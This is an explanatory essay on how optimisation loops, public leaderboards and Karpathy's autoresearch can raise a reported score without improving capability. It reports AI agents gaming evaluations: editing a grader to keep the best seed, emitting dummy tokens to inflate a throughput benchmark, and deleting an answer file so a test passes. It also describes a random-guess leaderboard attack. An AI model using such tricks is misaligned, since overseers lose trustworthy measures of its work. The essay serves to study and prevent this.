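# Optimising a reported score in automated development loops: how the number can improve without the capability

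## What an automated development loop does and why its score can mislead

An automated development loop is a program that improves another program or a machine-learning model. It proposes a change, scores the changed version with a single number, keeps the change if the score improves, and repeats. Researchers in evolutionary computation have evolved designs this way for decades. Language models now write many of the proposals, so a loop can rework a whole training procedure without a person choosing any of the steps. The loop keeps any change that improves the score, even if the ability the score is meant to measure stays the same.

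The cycle fits in seven lines:

```
best, best_score = start, evaluate(start)
while budget remains:
    candidate = propose(best, history)
    score = evaluate(candidate)
    if score > best_score:
        best, best_score = candidate, score
report best, best_score
```

The *optimiser* is whatever implements `propose`, such as random mutation, a search algorithm, or a language model with access to a terminal. Each version it proposes is a *candidate*. The *evaluator* is the data and code that score a candidate, and the single number it returns is the *endpoint statistic*. The `if` line is the *acceptance rule*, here the simplest possible one. The *capability* is how well the system performs the work people want it for. It appears nowhere in the code, where the endpoint statistic stands in for it.

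Development loops in use usually prevent the optimiser from editing the evaluator. Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, the template for *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), freezes the evaluation file and lets the agent edit only the training file. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), an external evaluator measures each run and appends the score, the timing and any failure to a record that the next agent reads before making its own proposal. Because the measurement happens outside the editable code, a candidate cannot raise its score just by printing a higher number. This safeguard is useful, but it blocks only one of the ways a score can rise without the capability improving.

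### Four sources of a false gain

Suppose a development loop is improving a classifier that marks which customer messages are complaints. The test file holds 1,000 messages with their correct labels. The current best version gets 700 right and a candidate gets 712, so the loop keeps the candidate.

The capability may have risen, for example because the change taught the classifier to recognise sarcasm, in which case it will go on catching about 12 more messages in every 1,000. But chance alone could produce the same gain. A classifier trained twice from different random starting points will answer some borderline messages differently. Suppose every proposed change, useful or not, flips 60 such answers, each as likely to turn from wrong to right as from right to wrong. A useless change then has roughly an 8% chance of coming out 12 or more ahead, and among twenty independent useless changes,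 the chance that at least one does so is about 80%. The loop keeps the lucky change and discards the others, so the score overstates the improvement. Statisticians call this selection bias, or the winner's curse.

The candidate may instead fit the particular messages in the file. An optimiser that learns which rows it got wrong can correct twelve of them by writing twelve rules, such as one that labels any message mentioning a certain order number as a complaint. Retraining would remove a gain that came from chance, but it would not remove this one. Only a test on new messages would reveal the overfitting.

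The test conditions may also differ from the ones that matter. Suppose all 1,000 messages came through a web form with a limit of 300 characters, while most customers write long e-mails. A candidate that reads only the first 300 characters, and uses the saved computing time to run a larger model, gets 12 more messages right than its predecessor and would make a similar gain on any new batch from the form. It does worse than its predecessor on e-mails, because customers often don't reach the complaint until the last paragraph.

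Finally, the evaluator may be defective. Suppose the scoring script counts a missing answer as correct. If the candidate crashes on 12 difficult messages that the old version got wrong, its score rises by 12. Fresh data would not expose the error, because the same script would score it. To find the error, someone has to read the script or write a second one.

As bookkeeping, then:

change in visible score = change in capability + noise + fit to the items + mismatch of conditions + evaluator defects

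The terms can have opposite signs, so the score can rise by 12 while the capability falls, and the terms cannot be worked out from the number 712 alone. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, had this problem with a loop that builds benchmarks. An agent writes test tasks, and the loop prefers tasks on which other models score low. Low scores should mean the tasks are hard, but a broken task or a faulty grader also lowers the score. They therefore extended the acceptance rule so that a language model reviews each version on five criteria, including correctness and feasibility, and the loop does not build on a version that fails any of them. In one run, the fifth version reached the lowest solver score so far, 47.4 out of 100, but failed on feasibility. The loop went back to the third version, and by the eighth it had reached 43.5 with all five criteria met. The reviewer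 was the same model that wrote the tasks, so its approval is weak evidence that the final benchmark is sound, but its rejection of the fifth version still shows how a rule based on the score alone would have gone wrong.

The most common safeguard is a second measurement. The *visible score* is the one the loop optimises. A *hidden score* comes from held-out data or tests that the optimiser can't access, and the *gap* is a candidate's visible score minus its hidden score. If the classifier gets 71.2% on the visible messages and 70.1% on 1,000 hidden ones, the gap is 1.1 percentage points. With files of that size, chance moves the gap by about two points either way, so it could explain a gap of 1.1 points but probably not one of eight. A large gap points to noise or to fit, because luck and memorised rows don't raise the score on new messages. A gap of zero doesn't rule out a mismatch or a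 defect, which raises both scores together if the hidden messages came through the same web form and go through the same faulty script.

### Why no intent is needed

Reward hacking means raising a score without achieving what its designers meant it to reward. Despite the name, it need not be deliberate. The term can cover gains from evaluator defects, mismatched conditions or fitting to the test items, but not gains from noise, which are luck.

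*The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) makes the same argument about a different loop, in which scientists are selected by how much they publish. Natural selection requires variation, effects of that variation on survival or reproduction, and inheritance. Laboratories meet these conditions because their methods vary, scientists whose methods yield more papers get more jobs, and students copy their teachers. In the paper's model, selection for output leads to poorer methods and more false discoveries even though no researcher cheats. Replication slows the decline but does not stop it. The paper's survey of published reviews is consistent with the model, though it cannot prove the mechanism. It found that studies in the social and behavioural sciences had an average power of 0.24 to detect a small effect, with no sign of improvement over six decades of appeals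 for larger samples.

The seven lines of code meet all three conditions. Proposals vary, the acceptance rule keeps some and discards others based on their scores, and each accepted candidate is the parent of the next. If one proposal in fifty happens to raise the score through a flaw in the evaluator, the loop will keep it just as it would keep a real improvement.

Evolutionary computation has a long record of scores improving without the intended capability. Researchers write a *fitness function*, a metric that decides which candidates breed. For a walking robot, it might be the distance covered before the robot falls. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected 32 first-hand accounts of surprising results, and two of their four categories are misspecified fitness functions and the exploitation of unknown bugs. Because they asked for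 surprises, the collection doesn't show how often such results occur, but it does show that a process without foresight can produce them. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions an evolved circuit that was supposed to contain an oscillator but instead passed its test in the laboratory by picking up radio signals from nearby computers. When GenProg, a system that repairs software by evolution, faced a test that compared a program's output with a stored file of correct answers, it deleted the file and the test passed.

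### What changes when the optimiser can read the evaluator

Random mutation finds a flaw in the evaluation only by chance, whereas a language-model agent can look for one by reading the evaluation code. Li and colleagues point out that even when a separate environment computes the final score on held-out data, the agent may be able to infer how the score is computed and shape its solution to the metric. They define reward hacking as obtaining reward by subverting the measurement rather than by accomplishing the task. Using a pretrained model or cutting computation while still doing the task is legitimate. Recognising a hack therefore requires reading what the agent did, because the score alone doesn't show how it was obtained.

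The hacks catalogued from research agents would be hard to reach by blind mutation. One agent edited the grader so that it kept the best random seed instead of averaging over seeds. Another used the fact that the test set's classes were equally common to force its predictions into the same proportions. In a task on the speed of language-model inference, an agent returned dummy tokens while the benchmark was running, which raised the measured throughput from 844 to 1,238 tokens per second. Several of these hacks take more than one step and bring no gain until the last. A loop that keeps only improvements would discard the first step each time, but an agent can plan the whole sequence.

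Making the evaluator read-only stops the agent from editing the grader but prevents little else. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test suite for this behaviour, the agent cannot change the evaluator, but the public test set includes the correct answers, and only the written instructions forbid using them directly.

Unlike mutation, an agent can be told not to hack the score, and this seems to help. In preliminary experiments, Li and colleagues found that agents rarely hacked when explicitly told not to. They saw so few kinds of natural hack that they planted artificial ones in 128 of the 169 agent records in their benchmark for detecting hacks. The finding about instructions comes from a pilot, so it supports only a tentative conclusion. Even a perfectly obedient agent leaves the acceptance rule unchanged, and among fifty honest proposals that rule still favours those that score well by luck.

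### Goodhart's law and its variants

The economist Charles Goodhart described the general principle in 1975, when he wrote about monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the principle its familiar wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

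In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) use the term "Goodhart effect" for cases where optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They distinguish four variants, which often occur together and only partly match the four sources of a false gain.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise in the metric. If the metric is the goal plus random error, M = G + error, then selecting for high M also selects for high error, so we should expect G to fall short of M when M is high. Manheim and Garrabrant call this unavoidable for any inexact metric, while *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it apparently the easiest variant to beat. Both can be right, because the error never goes away but someone who knows its size can discount for it.

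*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection pushes the system into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Mismatched conditions fall into this category. Accuracy on short messages is a fair guide to accuracy on long ones among ordinary classifiers, but not among classifiers that read only 300 characters, which the loop selected for. Estimating a discount from ordinary candidates would not have revealed this problem. Some evaluator defects work the same way, as in Manheim and Garrabrant's example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limits.

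In *causal* Goodhart, an intervention breaks the link between goal and metric. One form acts on a variable between them. Capability normally determines the answers on the 1,000 rows, and those answers determine the score, so writing the answers in by rule stops the score from depending on capability. This is deliberate fit to the items; fit that arises through selection alone is closer to the regressional kind. Another form sets the metric directly, as when a teacher changes the grades. Editing the grader or deleting an answer file belongs to this form.

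*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second agent with its own goals. That agent works through the other mechanisms, so this variant does not add a fifth source. A language model told to maximise a score resembles the people in the (possibly apocryphal) colonial story who bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) set this variant aside because the models in its experiments were not powerful enough to carry it out, but the agents that returned dummy tokens evidently were powerful enough.

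El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak law, under which over-optimising the metric is useless for the goal, from a strong law, under which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the metric and the goal. Long tails, where very large discrepancies are not so rare, favour the harmful case. A bug that awards full marks to an empty program seems closer to the long-tailed case than ordinary test noise does.

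### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse and colleagues gave reward hacking its first formal definition. A *policy* π is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the total reward one expects from following it. Two reward functions, a true one and a proxy, are *hackable* relative to a set of policies and an environment if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

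One function strictly prefers π′ and the other strictly prefers π. If no such pair exists, the two functions are *unhackable*.

In their cleaning robot example, a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen are each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable, because it never ranks a worse cleaning above a better one. Ignoring the bedroom too is enough to make the proxy hackable, because it then scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, while the owner prefers the reverse.

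A reward function is *trivial* on a set of policies if it gives them all the same value, and two reward functions are *equivalent* if they put the policies in the same order. The main theorem is that if a policy set contains an open set, any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on the policy set are equivalent on it. Containing an open set roughly means that one can adjust the action probabilities slightly in any direction and stay inside the policy set. The set of all policies that may choose actions at random meets this condition, so a non-trivial proxy is safe for a non-trivial goal on that set only if it orders all the policies exactly as the goal does. The theorem holds because expected reward is linear in how often a policy visits each state and takes each action. If two reward functions point in different directions, some small change in policy therefore raises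 expected reward on one and lowers it on the other.

If the set of policies is finite, every reward function has a non-trivial, non-equivalent proxy that is unhackable with respect to it, provided the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added this condition as a correction.

A development loop tries finitely many candidates, so the impossibility result does not rule out every score it might use. The finite result shows only that some imperfect but unhackable score exists, and the engineer's score may not be one. With an unhackable score, no step can raise the score while lowering the capability, but a step can still raise the score and leave the capability unchanged, which may be what happened between 700 and 712. The theory does not cover noise, since J is an expected value.

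Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because a single misordered pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if no optimiser would ever reach that pair. A less strict definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), applies to a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy. The proxy is hackable if the policy that scores best on it does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. In a loop whose reference is the starting program, this means that the fully optimised candidate is worse than the starting program. Neither definition predicts what a particular optimiser will do. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and they leave it to experiment to establish how often hacking happens and how severe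 it is.

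## Public leaderboards: choosing the best of many noisy scores

A public leaderboard is a development loop in which people propose the changes. Competitors submit models, which are scored on a fixed test set, and each team builds on whatever scored best. Some test sets have been used this way for a decade, on thousands of candidates, so there is a long record of how repeated selection affects scores. Leaderboards are also the natural place to study noise, which the theory of hackable proxies leaves out.

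### How far luck carries the winner

Take the complaint classifier again. Suppose it labels 70% of all messages correctly, and the 1,000 test messages are a random sample. Each message scores 1 or 0, with a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so the standard error of the average is

√(0.21 / 1,000) = 0.0145, or 1.45 percentage points.

To estimate the size of the winner's curse, suppose the loop scores N candidates, each with a true accuracy of 70%, and reports the best score. The errors in the scores are approximately normal, and the largest of N independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.54 when N is 10 and 2.51 when N is 100. With a standard error of 1.45 points, the best of 100 candidates will therefore score 2.51 × 1.45 = 3.6 points too high on average. The loop will report about 73.6% for a candidate whose true accuracy is 70%.

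Independent errors are the worst case. Versions of one program tend to stumble over the same messages, so their errors correlate. Call the correlation ρ and split each candidate's error into a part that all candidates share and a part of its own. An easy batch of messages lifts every candidate together, which cannot affect who wins and averages out to nothing over possible test sets. Only the candidate's own part, with a standard deviation of σ√(1 − ρ), feeds the winner's curse:

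expected overstatement = m × σ × √(1 − ρ)

| Equally good candidates | Overstatement, independent errors | Overstatement, errors correlated at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 points | 1.0 point |
| 100 | 3.6 points | 1.6 points |
| 1,000 | 4.7 points | 2.1 points |

A correlation of 0.8 is plausible. If a useless change flips 60 answers in 1,000, as in the earlier example, the errors of the old and new versions correlate at about 0.86. The table also shows that the bias grows slowly, with ten times as many candidates adding only about a point. Enlarging the test set helps more predictably, since four times as many messages halve every figure.

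### How much of a lead is real

Real candidates are not all equally good, and the best score does carry some information about which one is better. Suppose true accuracies vary around their average with a standard deviation τ of 0.5 points, while the noise σ is still 1.45. If both follow normal curves and the errors are independent, the best estimate of a candidate's true lead over the average is

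true lead = observed lead × τ² / (τ² + σ²) = observed lead × 0.25 / 2.35.

The factor is about 0.11, so only about a tenth of an observed lead is real. Statisticians call this correction *shrinkage*. Among 100 such candidates, the winner should appear about 3.8 points above the average, but its true lead should be about 0.4 points. Picking the winner was still the right decision because it does better than a random choice, but the 3.8-point lead overstates how much better.

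The share of the lead that is real depends on how strongly the errors correlate and how much the candidates differ in true accuracy. If the errors correlate at 0.8, the noise that separates candidates is smaller and more than a third of the lead is real. Late in a run, the loop may already have found the large improvements, leaving proposals that differ by only 0.2 points in true accuracy. With independent errors, the share then falls to about 2%, so an acceptance rule that was tolerable at the start can end up choosing almost entirely by luck.

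Leads at the top of actual leaderboards can be just as small. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, examined a contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, in which 200 teams predicted the quality of photographs. They compared the ten best submissions on the public leaderboard using 8,400 further examples. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found that only the eighth and ninth differed significantly from the leader.

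### A curve that cannot fall

Papers about development loops often plot the best score so far against the number of attempts. After attempt t, that quantity is

best(t) = the larger of best(t − 1) and score(t),

so it can stay level or rise, but it cannot fall, however bad the new candidates are. Among independent and equally good candidates, attempt t sets a record with probability 1/t. A hundred attempts therefore produce about five records, counting the first, and the waits between them tend to lengthen. Plotted, this looks like research: quick early gains, then plateaus broken by an occasional jump.

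*Parthenon Law* (Geng and Liu, 2026) describes a loop of this kind for legal work. The loop improves the *harness* around a fixed language model, meaning the tools, reference data and written procedures (called skills) it uses. One agent drafts legal documents, a separate evaluator grades them against a hidden rubric, and a third agent proposes edits to the harness after reading redacted failure reports. The experiment ran for ten rounds on ten hard tasks, starting from an empty harness. The raw scores swung by several points between rounds and never settled. The loop accepted a new harness only if it scored higher than the last accepted one, and with OpenAI's Codex agent and the GPT-5.4-mini model, the accepted score rose from 45.3% to 55.8%.

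A running maximum of noise also has the jumps and plateaus that Geng and Liu read as the mark of a missing control being added, so the size of the climb matters more than its shape. The ten tasks have 545 grading criteria in total. If the system passed or failed each one by coin toss, the pooled score would have a standard deviation of 2.1 points, and the best of ten runs with no improvement would beat the average run by about 3.3 points. The 10.5-point climb is well beyond that. But Geng and Liu describe the rule as comparing the "per-task pass rate" and plot a separate curve for each task, so the rule may have kept the best result on each task separately. Each task has about 55 criteria and a standard deviation of 6.8 points, so keeping the best of ten results on each would raise the score by about 10.4 points on average, even with no improvement.

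Coin tosses are a crude model because criteria that the agent always passes add no noise, and criteria that fail together, because the agent has misread the whole matter, add more than independent tosses would. The climb may have been a real improvement, but the curve is not enough to rule out luck. Running the unedited harness ten times and applying the same rule would have given a baseline.

Geng and Liu also repeated the loop with Anthropic's Claude Code agent and the Haiku 4.5 model, and the two loops finished within 0.4 points of each other. This match, which they treat as the central result, is weaker than it looks. Both loops selected on the same ten tasks with the same grading procedure, and if either score had a couple of points of noise, so close a match would be partly due to chance.

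The comparison on the whole benchmark, Harvey LAB, is much stronger. Each model attempted all 1,251 legal matters with and without the optimised harness. The share of criteria passed rose from 68.2% to 82.0% for GPT-5.4-mini, from 79.8% to 89.9% for GPT-5.5 and from 82.8% to 90.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Noise cannot plausibly produce gains of that size on so many matters. Longer answers don't explain them either, since GPT-5.5's documents became shorter. The number of matters with every criterion passed, a stricter measure, rose from 47 to 137 for GPT-5.5 but only from 148 to 150 for Sonnet.

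Overfitting to the test items is harder to rule out. The harness contains 1,251 skills, each assigned to a matter by its task identifier. To keep answers out of the skills, Geng and Liu hid the rubrics from the editing agent, used an audit to rewrite any task-specific text, and checked that the skills shared only general legal vocabulary with the rubrics. These are sensible precautions against copying, but they don't replace a test on matters not used to develop the harness, and Geng and Liu report no such test.

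### Climbing with random guesses

Taking the best of many scores is a slow way to inflate a result. Blum and Hardt describe a much faster one, which needs no model and never looks at the data. Suppose a leaderboard scores yes-or-no answers against n hidden labels. The attacker:

1. submits k answer sheets filled in at random;
2. keeps the sheets that scored at least 50%;
3. answers each question as the majority of the kept sheets did.

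A random sheet's score has a standard deviation of 1/(2√n) around one half. Sheets in the upper half are, on average, right about 0.4/√n more often than chance. This advantage is tiny on any one question, but a majority vote combines the advantages of many sheets. With about k/2 voters, the vote's advantage over guessing grows in proportion to √(k/n). Blum and Hardt prove that the attack gains an advantage of at least this order with probability two thirds if the leaderboard reports each score to within 1/√n.

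With 4,000 hidden labels, the best single sheet out of 1,000 should score about 52.6%, and the majority vote built from the same 1,000 sheets should score about 61%. Both figures are inflated, since the true accuracy is 50% in each case. The vote scores higher because it uses the information in all the scores, while picking the best sheet discards most of it.

Blum and Hardt simulated an attack on a leaderboard with 12,000 labels, where the attacker didn't know which 4,000 determined the public score. Under Kaggle's usual scoring, rounded to five decimal places, the public score improved rapidly as submissions increased, while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed near one half. Blum and Hardt's own scoring rule, the Ladder, shows a new score only for a clear improvement, and it kept the bias small. *BAITBENCH* mentions an attack that climbed a public leaderboard by repeated queries,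 citing Moritz Hardt's 2026 synthesis of the benchmark literature.

In the terms used earlier, the attack turns noise into fit to the items. The labels are never released, but each score reveals a little about them. Any loop could do the same if its candidates may output arbitrary answers and it receives a precise score for each.

### What happened in real competitions

Human competitors seem to have hardly overfitted to the public leaderboard. In the photograph contest, which drew 1,785 valid submissions, Blum and Hardt found that the leading entries generally did slightly worse on the public examples than on the private ones. Overfitting would have the opposite effect, and the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

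*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) extended the comparison to 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Kaggle divides each test set into two parts. Competitors see their scores on the public part throughout, but they see their scores on the private part, which decides the final ranking, only at the end. Roelofs and colleagues looked for a gap between these visible and hidden scores among all submissions, then among the top 10% by public score, where selection should have widened it most. For competitions scored by accuracy, they also compared the differences with those that chance alone would produce.

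The contests showed little or no sign of substantial overfitting. Even among the highest scorers, any effect was typically below one percentage point of accuracy. Most of the exceptions had an identifiable flaw. In a contest on decoding brain recordings, the organisers divided the data by human subject instead of at random, so the public and private parts differed systematically. Another contest had 209 examples in each part, and at 70% accuracy a test set of that size has a standard error of 3.2 percentage points.

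Kaggle contests last a few months, but researchers had been tuning models against the image-recognition benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for almost ten years when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues studied them in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). No unused test data existed, so they collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet from the original image sources, following the original collection and labelling procedures as closely as they could. They then tested a decade's worth of published models on the new images.

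Every model did worse, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. At first sight this is the overfitting everyone feared. Recht and colleagues divide the difference in error rates into three parts:

old error − new error = effect of reuse + difference between the image populations + sampling error

Sampling error is about one point at these sizes, far too little to explain the drop. Comparing models with one another helps separate the other two parts. Later models had been through more rounds of tuning on the old test set, so if reuse explained the drop, a gain of one point on the old images should bring less than one point on the new ones. Instead, it brought 1.69 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.11 on ImageNet. The ranking also hardly changed, except where the leads were tiny. Two ImageNet models that had scored 82.9% and 82.5% both scored 72.2% on the new images, and the second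 of them moved from fourth place to first.

The remaining explanation was a difference in the images. Recht and colleagues built three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool of photographs, varying only how readily human labellers had agreed that an image showed its category. Average accuracy fell by 11.8 points on the version whose agreement rate was closest to the original's, and rose by 2.1 points on the version with the most agreement, so a detail of data cleaning could account for the whole drop.

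Recht and colleagues acknowledge that their design would not detect reuse that inflated every model's score by about the same number of points, because the slope would look the same. Harder images can also spread out the scores of models that were close to the maximum, which might hide a small effect of reuse. Roelofs and colleagues avoid both problems because most Kaggle splits are random, so the two parts come from the same population. Together the studies make a strong case that ordinary competition produced real progress, but any particular winner's reported score is still subject to the winner's curse.

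Researchers do not always keep a second test set to check their best score. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) notes that many tune their settings and report their final results on the same labels, because the official test labels are often withheld. On ImageNet, they use the validation set for both, and the published code for several well-known models prints "test" beside the validation score.

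### Why people overfitted so little

One explanation is that ρ, in the formula for selection bias above, is high. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania et al., 2019) found that the models proposed for ImageNet make strikingly similar predictions, and proved that such similarity limits overfitting. A thousand variations on one kind of network therefore provide far fewer than a thousand independent chances of a lucky score.

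Test sets with more categories are also harder to overfit through repeated use, according to *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019). This is plausible because the majority-vote attack relies on the scores of random answer sheets. When the answers are yes or no, a random guess is right half the time, so the scores vary and each one gives some information about the correct answers. With ImageNet's 1,000 categories, a random guess is almost always wrong, so the score of a random answer sheet reveals almost nothing.

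Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers may also be following something like the Ladder without meaning to. If they use a test only to learn whether the latest model clearly beats the previous best, most of the information in the scores doesn't affect the next design.

A further explanation concerns the candidates themselves. Competitors submit models that a standard training procedure has produced from the training data, and these are a tiny fraction of all possible answer sheets. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, make this idea precise. Suppose that a final model depends on the test data only through a message drawn from a list of M possible messages, fixed in advance. Then, with probability 1 − δ, its test score differs from its true performance by at most

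√(ln(2M/δ) / 2n).

With a million possible messages, 10,000 test items and δ at 5%, the limit is 3 points, however many experiments were run to choose the message.

Bertran and colleagues tested whether real strategies are that short, using automated research agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus. An *explorer* agent improved a model by trial and error against validation scores. Another agent summarised the winning strategy in at most 32 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A fresh *reproducer* agent then received the summary and the training data, but not the validation set. Across eight datasets, the reproducers largely matched the explorers. One language-model recipe with about 30 unusual choices could still be reproduced from a 16-token summary, but not from an eight-token one. The explorers had mostly learned general techniques from the validation set, and these can be described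 in a few words.

The agents could also be made to overfit. When Bertran and colleagues gave explorers the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Reproducers working from short summaries lost these gains, as the theory predicts, because hundreds of memorised answers do not fit into 32 tokens. The low rate of overfitting in human competitions therefore depends on how people and agents usually work, and it may not hold in a loop with different data access or instructions.

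Even ordinary automatic tuning gives more cause for concern than Kaggle. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found overtuning, which is overfitting caused by the tuning itself, in about 40% of the runs it examined.

### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

Kaggle's protection comes partly from its rules, because the score that guides competitors does not decide who wins. Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard for language models, lacked this separation. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Bradley-Terry, a statistical model of paired contests, converts the votes into an Arena score.

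Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test several private versions of a model and publish only the one they preferred. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on the Arena's separate vision leaderboard, and ten from Google between January and March 2025. They found none from academic laboratories. The paper discloses that several of its contributors work at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

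Singh and colleagues measured this best-of-N problem directly by entering the same Cohere model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. The margins of error were about 20 points each way, so the difference is noise, but a company that could withdraw the lower score would have ranked above four more models without improving its own. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

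How much a company gains from many versions is less certain. In the paper's simulation, 20 versions raise the best score by about 50 points according to the main text, but ten versions raise it by about 100 according to the summary of the same results. If the margins of error are the usual 95% intervals, noise alone would put the best score among 27 identical models a little over 20 points too high. Any further gain comes from real differences between versions. A company that picks a version voters truly prefer has improved its product by the Arena's standard, and only the part of the gain due to noise would disappear in a new round of voting.

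Private versions also collect data, and training on it can produce a gain that fresh votes would not remove. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built to resemble the Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Performance on other tasks improved little. This is the mismatch of conditions described earlier, since the model gets better at what Arena visitors ask and reward, which may not be what other users need.

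In December 2024, after Singh and colleagues first questioned them, the organisers published a policy promising to show models to voters at consistent rates. Singh and colleagues still found large differences in early 2025, with some companies' models appearing in up to 34% of a day's contests and others' never in more than about 3%. They accept that private testing has legitimate uses, but propose a public limit on how many versions a company can test at once, such as three, and permanent publication of every score. Luck would still inflate the winning score, but anyone who knew how many versions a company had tried, and how noisy each score was, could estimate how much to subtract.

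## Karpathy's autoresearch: judging a model after five minutes of training

The models on those leaderboards had finished training before anyone scored them. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a development loop that scores small language models after only five minutes of training. Luck affects these scores, as it affects any others. They can also mislead because a change that helps a model over five minutes of training may do nothing for it, or harm it, over several hours.

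### Three files and one number

Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026) runs on a single graphics processor and has three main files. `prepare.py` downloads the text, builds the tokenizer (which cuts text into tokens) and contains the scoring function. The agent may not edit this file. `train.py` contains the model and its training procedure, and the agent may change anything there, from the number of layers to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model's weights. `program.md` contains the agent's plain-English instructions, which the human edits.

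*Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) uses the same task and lists the parts of `prepare.py` that the agent must not touch, including the time budget, the number of evaluation tokens, the data-loading code and the scoring code. This is weaker protection than a separate evaluator because the loop reads the score from the printed output of `train.py`, which the agent edits. The loop therefore relies on the agent to call the real scoring function and print the result unaltered.

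The score is validation bits per byte, or val_bpb, and lower is better. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing. In the definition that *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (2026) gives, the evaluator adds up these losses over the validation text, divides by the text's length in bytes, and divides by ln 2 to convert to bits:

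val_bpb = total loss / (bytes of text × ln 2)

If tokens average four bytes and the average loss is 2.77, the score is 2.77 / (4 × 0.693), or about 1.0. Such a model could in principle compress each eight-bit byte to about one bit. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens allows a fair comparison between models that split text into tokens of different sizes.

Each run gets five minutes of clock time, not counting start-up, which allows about 12 experiments an hour and 100 overnight. If the score improves in a single run, the agent keeps the change, and otherwise it goes back to the previous version. Karpathy says the fixed budget makes very different changes directly comparable and lets the loop find the best model for a given machine in that time. He notes that it also means results from different machines are not comparable.

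### What the published sessions found

VentureBeat reported that the agent ran 126 experiments in one overnight session and lowered val_bpb from 0.9979 to 0.9697, a drop of 2.8%. *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained* also lists a session of 89 experiments that reached 0.9773. The longer session began by applying the shorter one's main discoveries, so the two results are not independent. According to adlrocha's *Auto-research*, the biggest gain came from halving the batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update of its weights.

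Some changes that improved the score in one session did not help in the next. Two examples were raising the learning rate gradually over the first 5% of training and using random seed 137. A seed only fixes the random choices in a run, such as the starting weights, so a gain from changing it is luck, but a rule that compares single runs will still accept the change.

Luck probably accounts for little of Karpathy's 0.028 (2.8%) improvement, though it could easily decide between two changes worth 0.0002 each. The evidence is indirect. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) ran nine tuning methods on this task for 24 hours each, three times, from a starting score of about 0.991. Their weakest code-editing agent, a model with 0.8 billion parameters, made about 370 attempts per run, and its best score averaged 0.9910. If luck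 could move the score by several thousandths, the best of those attempts should have beaten the starting score by about that much, unless nearly all the edits actually made the model worse.

Changing the seed adds more noise than rerunning the same one, as Prime Intellect found in a similar contest for research agents. Rerunning an identical recipe on the same seed still changed the loss slightly, because graphics processors are not fully deterministic. Some agents discovered this and began to compare recipes on a shared seed, which detects smaller differences with the same amount of compute but doesn't show whether a change helps on other seeds. *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) uses a stricter rule for a team of agents working on Karpathy's task. If an improvement is small enough to be noise, an agent must confirm it on a second seed before the team adopts it.

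Fortune (2026) reported another criticism, that Karpathy had rediscovered part of AutoML, the established practice of tuning models automatically. Ferreira and colleagues' results give this some support. A standard tuning algorithm that could adjust only 14 settings reached 0.9768 on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, which could rewrite the whole training file, reached 0.9770. Much of what the agent finds may therefore be settings that suit this model and training budget, and the best settings change with the budget.

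### Two learning curves that cross

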